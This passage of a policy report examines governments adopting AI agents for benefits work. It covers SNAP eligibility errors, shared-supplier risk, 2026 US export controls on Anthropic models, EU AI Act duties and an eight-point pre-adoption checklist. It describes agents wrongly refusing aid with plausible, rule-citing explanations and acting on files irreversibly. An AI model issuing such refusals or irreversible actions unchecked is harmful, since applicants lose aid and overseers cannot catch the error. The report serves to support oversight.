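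The agent then searches for earlier cases. In the home state, a statewide database closes old cases overnight, but in the receiving state, counties keep their own files. The children moved out of their father's home in the summer but still appear in his case in another county. Nobody may belong to two SNAP households at once, so the agent pauses the claim until the mother proves that the children live with her, whereas an experienced caseworker would have phoned the other county.

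The next step is the interview, which the agent books through an online calendar in the home state. The receiving state's county offices take bookings by telephone and have never published how to reschedule a missed appointment. If the mother misses hers because she was at work, the agent has no instructions to follow.

Finally, a caseworker gets a page that lists an income of $4,050 and the limit of $2,990, cites a section of the manual and recommends refusal. The limit and the citation are correct, but the income is wrong. To find the mistake, the caseworker would have to open the payslips and notice that there are three. With 40 cases to clear that day, she might well sign without checking them.

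The income mistake would also be easy to miss in a test. It affects only people paid fortnightly whose true monthly income is between about $2,143 and $2,990, and only in the two months a year with three paydays.

### What agents add

Most risk scores had no effect until an official acted on them, but an agent can send the letter or close the file itself. The harm from a mistake therefore depends on how easily staff can reverse the action. Ukraine's ministry can cancel a wrong residency certificate, but a family refused food aid in error can't get back the month it went without. Both agents also failed most of their tasks in the international tests, which is another reason for caution, though stronger models have appeared since.

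When governments share a supplier, one fault can affect all of them at once. For example, a flaw in how Claude reads dates could affect British jobseekers and Maryland food-aid applicants on the same day. Suppose 50 states each buy from a different supplier, and each supplier has a 2% chance of a serious fault in a given year. On average, one state a year will have a fault. If all 50 states share one supplier with the same 2% chance, the average is still one state a year, but there is a 2% chance that all 50 have the fault at once and a 98% chance that none do.

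Sharing an agent also makes faults easier to find. If staff in any one state have a 10% chance of noticing a fault each month, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of 20 states with the same agent will notice it within a month. The supplier can then correct it for all 20 if that state reports it. This helps with faults in the shared model, but if the agent gets one county's interview rules wrong, only that county is likely to notice.

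Updating the model can also make a local test out of date. AI companies often replace their models and withdraw old ones, whereas a risk score stays the same until someone changes it. A new model can do worse than the old one on local questions, as one did in Vals AI's SNAP test.

Errors by AI agents may also be harder to see than those of earlier systems. In Illinois, journalists found the child-risk scores too extreme to believe, and in Arkansas, people noticed when their care hours fell. An agent's mistaken refusal looks like any other refusal, because it includes a polite explanation and cites a real rule.

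### Shared models and local control

The US government can quickly cut off a supplier's customers. In June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as everyone abroad, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

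Washington lifted the restrictions about two and a half weeks later. It had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so it is weak evidence that an established public service would shut down. But a government that had just moved to one of the two new models would have lost access on a Friday night, and neither that government nor Anthropic could have prevented it.

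American states can have the same problem. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that a separate dispute between the federal government and Anthropic had made the future of Maryland's project unclear. The state's technology secretary, Katie Savage, said Maryland would redirect the work if the partnership put it out of compliance. Changing the model may be quick, but the state would have to repeat its local tests on the new one.

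The case for sharing tools is largely about cost. If ten states used the tools from Maryland's $1.2 million project, development would cost each $120,000, less than Eckerd charged to set up its child-protection software in one place. States also have a financial reason to reduce errors, because under a 2025 federal law those with SNAP payment error rates above 6% will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Maryland's rate was 13.64%, which could cost it $240 million a year, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026). A shared tool that lowered the error rate by even a few percentage points could easily repay its cost, and a small state might not be able to build one alone.

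Supporters of local control worry about dependence. The Estonian Information System Authority warns that public services could come to depend on foreign proprietary products if they lack their own trust and governance layer. In *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Privacy International objects that outsiders can't see how commercial models store and process people's data, and argues that essential services should meet a higher standard of privacy. After the June order, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells an alternative to Anthropic's models, called it "a massive wake-up call" in BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*.

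Local control doesn't guarantee a better tool. Idaho wrote its own care-budget formula and ended up in court over it. A locally built language model could also be weaker than an American one in the country's own language. The Institute of the Estonian Language, which ranks models on their Estonian, has found that simpler and cheaper models often do worse. It wants Estonia to supply better Estonian training data to improve the models.

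A government can also control the software around a model without building the model. Ukraine's gateway controls what data Gemini receives, and Estonia's permission checks would work the same way with any company's agent. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that caseworkers in California are testing an open-source agent, made by the company Nava and the nonprofit Amplifi, that fills in benefit forms. Another county could inspect and change that code, which New Hampshire couldn't do with its child-protection software. This seems the most practical choice for a small government, although it still needs a few staff who understand the system.

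### Official guidance and the law

Guidance on agents is new and fairly general. In September 2026 an OECD working group of government officials published *Governing with agentic AI*. Its members expect agents to develop differently across their countries because laws, administrative traditions and technical capacity differ, and they think the technology is moving faster than the rules needed to keep it safe. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* recommends impact assessments, audits and consultation with citizens and civil servants, with stricter measures where the risks are higher. Levinson (2026) reports in *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption* that the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, has published a playbook to help state and local leaders prepare for agents and keep using them responsibly.

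More than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have an oversight framework and fewer than a third have a documented shutdown procedure, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026). The federal food agency encourages states to automate SNAP work, but Propel says that states still lack specific guidance on the role of agents, such as whether one may submit an application or conduct an eligibility interview.

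The European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 10(4), the data used to train, validate and test such a system must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. A Portuguese agency that bought a benefits agent tested only on Danish cases would have trouble meeting that standard.

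The rule doesn't apply yet. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

The duty falls on the system's provider, which is often its developer. But a public body that turns a general-purpose model into a system for judging benefit claims can become the provider, and must then meet the standard. It can't choose the text Google or Anthropic trained the model on, so in practice it has to rely mainly on test data. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human decision, unless they profile people. An agency might argue that an agent that only drafts refusals is exempt, although a busy caseworker may sign whatever it drafts.

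### Checks before adoption

The earlier failures suggest some checks that an agency can make before it lets an agent loose on real cases:

1. Ask how often the agent made mistakes in its home jurisdiction, and who measured them. Kent bought PredPol before anyone had established that it cut crime in Los Angeles.
2. Run the agent on several hundred old local cases that experienced staff have already decided, without letting it act. Advocates in Missouri audited a draft care formula in a similar way and found that more than half of recipients would have lost their care.
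3. List the records that the agent can't see, and make it report "no record found" separately from "nothing happened". Illinois had erased or failed to link many of the reports that its software needed.
4. Name the people who will check the agent's work, and give them the time and authority to overrule it. Nurses in Arkansas could not change the hours that the formula produced.
5. Make sure that the service behind each result can cope. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand referred almost a third of patients to specialists who were already scarce.
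6. Give separate permission for reading, acting and signing, as Estonia plans to, and require a person's approval for anything that is hard to undo.
7. Write into the contract that the supplier must give notice of model changes and that the agency keeps its data and test results. Maine had no access to its child-risk data after it stopped using Eckerd's model.
8. Tell people in plain language why they were refused and how to reach a human, and count the complaints. In Arkansas the recipients noticed the problem before the state had measured it.

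A group of small counties could share much of this work, including the contract and the list of difficult cases, but each would have to run the agent on its own records. Even then, a test can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one applicant in 200, a sample of 300 cases has about a 22% chance of missing it (0.995³⁰⁰). The agency would then learn of the fault only from complaints or later checks on live cases.
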